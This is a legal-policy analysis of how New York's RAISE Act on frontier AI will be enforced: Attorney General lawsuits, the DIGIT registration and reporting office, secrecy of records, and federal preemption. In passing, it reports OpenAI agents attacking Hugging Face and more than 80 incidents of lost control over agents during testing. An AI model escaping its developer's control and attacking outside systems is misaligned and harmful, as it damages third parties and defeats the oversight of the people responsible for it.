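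If repeated breaches of the RAISE Act count as illegality under section 63(12), the Attorney General could ask a judge to order a developer to publish its framework or follow it. The Attorney General could use the same argument against smaller frontier developers, whose duties are legally binding even though section 1427 sets no penalty for breaching them. A developer would reply that the legislature replaced injunctions in the act with a specific remedy. But section 1424 of the final law provides that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which includes section 63(12). The Attorney General seems to have the stronger argument, though no court has decided the question.

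This power would not restore the deployment ban. The RAISE Act no longer prohibits releasing a dangerous model, so the Attorney General would need to show fraud or a breach of another law.

Other states already use general laws against AI companies. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is seeking an injunction against OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices act and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that the public shares.

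California did much the same over the Hugging Face attack, although SB 53 had been in force there since January 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under it. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies". This resembles SB 53's ground for penalising a developer that breaks its own framework, but Bonta uses it to argue that the company misled the public.

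The general laws allow remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not. Xinhua reported that Bonta is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. SB 53's cap for a single violation is 400 times that amount, so the orders and the profits probably matter more to the state than the fines. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

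### Should only the state be able to sue?

Section 1427 keeps the June bill's clause against private suits. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, argues for leaving the enforcement of AI laws to the state. They say a public enforcer can investigate where a problem arose, let a company correct an honest mistake and reserve penalties for bad actors. In their view, lawyers who profit from each violation have reason to sue over technical breaches that harmed no one.

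They draw their examples from other fields. The federal law on unsolicited calls and texts lets consumers claim up to $1,500 per call or text, and plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than in 2023. In five years, one person filed over 600 suits against hotels they did not intend to stay at, alleging that the hotels' websites broke disability law. Federal courts can dismiss suits by people with no concrete injury, but the constitutional rule behind those dismissals does not bind state courts.

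The concern applies to the RAISE Act in one respect, since a missing document or a late report may harm nobody. But the examples involve laws that cover huge numbers of businesses, many too small to fight a lawsuit, while the RAISE Act's penalties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The legislature could also have removed most of the profit motive by letting private plaintiffs seek court orders but not money, as the March draft did for employees.

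The main objection to state-only enforcement is that it depends on one office. If the Attorney General lacks the staff or the will to bring a case, no one else can bring it, and outsiders may not find out why. When Fortune asked the California Attorney General's office about the alleged violation of SB 53, a representative would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This is normal for prosecutors, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an investigation is moving slowly or was never opened.

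Supporters of state enforcement can reply that a public office has better tools, since private plaintiffs usually have to file a case before they can demand documents. In September, weeks before suing OpenAI, Bonta's office served the company with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Even so, the state claims to have received little more than "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI did tell investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, compared with the 27 it had disclosed publicly. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026, which may ease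 the staffing problem, but enforcement still depends on one official's priorities.

The other objection is that the act gives nothing to people harmed by a violation. The state recovers the penalties, and section 1427 sets none of the money aside for victims. Goldberg and Hansen answer that injured people can already sue under other laws, and section 1424 preserves those remedies in New York. For example, in Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in California, Kristie Carrier is suing over the death of Alice Carrier. The claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

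Advocacy groups have also tried to act without an Attorney General. On 12 November 2026, four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development of their models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same general statute as Bonta's suit. The groups are seeking far more than they could have won through a private right of action under the RAISE Act, which no longer restricts development or release.

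These remedies work best after someone has suffered a provable injury. A New Yorker hurt by a model would have to prove negligence, a defect or some other recognized wrong, and that it caused the injury. A developer's breach of its own framework might help as evidence of negligence. Someone who merely discovers that a developer skipped a promised test can tell the Attorney General, but cannot enforce the promise under the RAISE Act.

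## The state oversight office and preparations for January 2027

The Attorney General brings lawsuits under the RAISE Act, but companies send their filings to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates New York's banks and insurers. Hochul promised "a new office to receive these reports" in her December 2025 signing message, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces. The final law put the office under the superintendent of financial services and made it responsible for implementing the act. The state named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

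### Registration, fees and daily penalties

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. Under section 1428, as printed by the New York State Senate, the statement must give the names the company does business under, its main address and New York offices, its owners, and three contacts for government inquiries. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, and may have none.

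The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. DIGIT can ask for more information, but the section itself doesn't require the developer to describe its models or their risks.

The section resembles a licensing rule in that operating without a statement is illegal, but it doesn't let DIGIT turn a company away for having a weak safety plan. A developer that files accurate information and pays its share meets the requirement.

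The department divides the cost of administering the act among the large developers in "pro rata shares". The law has no formula for the shares, which could be equal or depend on revenue. The choice would matter to a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue and was sharing the cost with Google. If the office cost $5 million a year and five companies paid equally, each would owe $1 million.

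DIGIT can impose one kind of penalty without going to court. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or that false information in it stays uncorrected. That is at most $365,000 in an ordinary year, or about 0.07% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. DIGIT can also charge "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This might mean a penalty on top of the debt or only the debt itself, in which case a company would lose little by paying late.

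The daily penalty is "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the act. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a disclosure statement is one of the documents developers must transmit, and that failing to transmit one can lead to a lawsuit and a penalty of up to $1 million. DIGIT's daily penalty would take 1,000 days to reach that sum. A developer would answer that the legislature set a specific, smaller penalty for this failure, but the words "in addition" weaken that answer.

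The penalty clause also contains a drafting error. It refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A court would probably read the term as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a company contesting a penalty could raise the point.

### What DIGIT receives and what it passes on

DIGIT must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, which the act defines as four kinds of event. A report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Developers usually have 72 hours to report an incident. DIGIT must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

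Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These may be the more useful filings. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were instances of an unreleased research model. However, the quality of the summaries will depend on the underlying assessments, and the act leaves the method of assessment to each company's framework.

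Under the June bill, developers would have sent incident reports straight to the Attorney General. Now the reports go to DIGIT, which may pass them and risk summaries to other government bodies and must "consider" passing them to the Attorney General. DIGIT has no deadline for deciding and does not have to explain a refusal. The governor appoints the superintendent who oversees DIGIT, so an official in the governor's administration controls how the elected Attorney General, who enforces the act, ordinarily learns of an incident. The Attorney General can still open an investigation without a referral.

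The two offices divide the work as follows:

| Failure by a large frontier developer | DIGIT | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, after a hearing | May be able to sue |
| Unpaid share of costs | Can charge the amount owed | No specific penalty |
| Missing or late incident report | No penalty of its own | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| Missing summary of internal-use risks | No penalty of its own | Up to $1m, then $3m |
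| Missing framework, or failure to follow it | No penalty of its own | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| Materially false statement about catastrophic risk | No penalty of its own | Up to $1m, then $3m |

DIGIT is the office most likely to notice a missing quarterly summary, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for it. Enforcement will depend heavily on how well the two offices share information.

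DIGIT can also make rules to implement the act. It can consider new reporting or publication duties if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require developers to provide information after an incident, or to send it the frameworks they now only have to publish. These rules could give the Attorney General more grounds to sue, such as a developer's failure to produce a newly required document. They could not easily bring back the June bill's deployment ban, because DIGIT's rulemaking power covers carrying out the act and collecting information, and the act no longer forbids risky releases.

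### What outsiders can see

New York's Freedom of Information Law lets anyone request government records. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal-use risk assessments from this law, including copies that DIGIT passes to other agencies. If a journalist suspected that a developer had lost control of a model and asked for the incident report, the state could refuse.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. An incident report might describe a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed, and companies may be more candid if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read what they file. But the exemption has no time limit, so it still applies after the company has fixed the problem. It also makes the state's performance hard to judge, because outsiders might never find out if DIGIT received a report of a serious incident and did nothing.

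DIGIT will publish an annual report, beginning on 1 January 2028, with anonymized and aggregated information on incidents. The report goes to the governor and legislative leaders and can recommend changes to the act. Anonymizing the information may be difficult because the act covers so few companies, and DIGIT could end up omitting the details that would make it useful. DIGIT must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The records law exemption doesn't mention the statements themselves, so a request for a company's ownership list might succeed unless one of the law's general exceptions applied.

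Narayan proposes that New York share the confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The act seems to allow this, since it lets DIGIT send reports to "other governmental entities" without limiting them to New York's. But New York's exemption does not override another state's public records law, so DIGIT would need to be sure that the receiving state could keep the reports confidential too.

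### Staffing and registration in 2026

On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman. He will be deputy director and oversee the act's rollout (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. His compliance background suits an office that will mostly handle filings, but judging a laboratory's risk assessments also takes technical expertise.

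Some of that expertise may come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY's January announcement, *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), lists the funding as a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state. Hochul formally launched the center on 10 November. Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that the center will bring together more than 80 researchers, who will use Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium, to evaluate advanced systems and safety frameworks.

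The center will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The reviews could help the Attorney General show that a framework lacks the detail the law requires. But the act doesn't mention the center or give it a right to test unreleased models or read redacted passages. To do either, it would have to rely on the companies' cooperation or on whatever DIGIT could share.

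DIGIT opened its registration portal on the same day. Chip Dispatch reports that a spokesperson declined to specify what the state would do to companies that failed to register. The only penalty the act specifically attaches to failing to register is the $1,000 a day, although the article presents the fines of $1 million and $3 million as the consequence.

No public list of registered developers seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have to register. The deadline is 1 January, so the lack of a list in December doesn't indicate that companies are refusing to register.

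### The Attorney General's ASSET Unit

Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit.

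The unit has many other responsibilities. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, along with laws on chatbots and on intimate images made or altered with AI. The unit will also draft policy proposals and give technical help to other investigations. Further protections for children who use chatbots take effect in June 2027, and *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a staff report by Fingerlakes1.com, includes enforcing them among the unit's tasks. RAISE Act cases could easily get less attention when staff are short, because a missing risk summary, unlike a scam or harm to a child, doesn't produce identifiable victims or complaints.

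StateScoop does not report the unit's staffing or budget. The companies' payments under section 1428 may not fund it, since the Department of Financial Services collects them to cover the cost of administering the act. Without more money for the Attorney General's office, the office that receives reports could be well funded while the team that decides which to act on is small.

James has also sought information from sources other than DIGIT. In September, her office publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous or potentially illegal AI development, according to Spangler. Employees can use it to report a skipped safety test, but it doesn't replace the March draft's protection against retaliation, which the final law lacks.

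### Talk of further requirements

At the September announcement, Hochul said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI system. Spangler notes similar proposals from Governor Newsom in California and from U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Lieu and Moran's bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a covered system.

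DIGIT could probably make developers report how they would shut down a model. Making them build a shutdown mechanism would go beyond reporting, so it would probably need a new law. Until then, the Attorney General could enforce a shutdown requirement only against a developer that had promised such a mechanism in its own framework.

New York may also benefit from a stricter law in Illinois. SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent safety audits, a requirement New York dropped from its own bill in June 2025. Many of the same companies will presumably fall under both laws. If an Illinois audit found that a company had broken a framework it also used in New York, and James's office could obtain the finding, the office could use it as evidence. The RAISE Act itself doesn't require companies to produce such evidence.

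### The federal threat

In December 2025, while Hochul and legislators were negotiating over the June bill, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy.

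JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not preempt, or override, state law, and that any challenge would need further agency action or a court case. Developers therefore have to comply with the RAISE Act unless a court or Congress stops it. StateScoop overstates the order's effect by describing it as a ban on states enforcing their AI laws.

The Justice Department's obvious argument would be preemption, but that requires a valid federal law or regulation that overrides New York's. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted in October 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). That is right about a president acting alone but too broad about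 agencies, whose regulations can override state law when Congress has given them the authority. EPIC's position is strong here mainly because Congress has not passed a general AI statute granting that authority.

A challenger could also argue that the act burdens interstate commerce, because companies sell the same models across the country and a framework written for New York affects how they work everywhere. But the act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A challenger would have to show that the RAISE Act's burdens were clearly excessive compared with its benefits. That looks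 hard because California already requires much of the same paperwork.

The compelled-speech argument, which NetChoice raised against the June bill, might do better against parts of the law. Courts are usually more willing to uphold rules that make businesses disclose plain facts, such as a model's release date or a company's owners. Explaining how a company handles catastrophic risk involves more judgment, so the company could argue that the state is forcing it to speak on a disputed subject. New York could reply that the company chooses its own safety policy and only has to describe it accurately. A successful challenge might not end the act, because if a court strikes down one provision, a severability clause keeps the rest in force.

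The response from New York's officials has so far been mostly political. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", and James joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would have restricted state AI safeguards. No federal suit against the RAISE Act appears to have been filed as of early December 2026. Addicting Info treats the court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

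Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the executive order cannot do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law.

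Much of the RAISE Act would seem to fall within that ban, especially the rules on internal use. New York might argue that a transparency report published on release concerns deployment rather than development. StateScoop reported in mid-November that the proposal, called the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced.

### Accepting federal incident reports

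The RAISE Act lets developers meet New York's incident reporting duty by following a federal standard that DIGIT has designated. DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and if it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The developer must tell DIGIT that it intends to follow the federal standard, and must send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities.

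A developer that chose to comply through a federal standard would violate New York's law if it failed to meet that standard. Because DIGIT can designate a guidance document, a federal recommendation that is voluntary elsewhere could become binding on that developer. DIGIT must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying, for example because the federal government weakened it.

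The clause would help New York answer a claim that companies could not satisfy both governments' reporting rules, but it would do little to answer the broader complaint about a patchwork, because it covers only incident reports. A developer using it would still have to register with DIGIT, pay its share of the costs, publish its framework and transparency reports, and send in summaries of internal-use risk.
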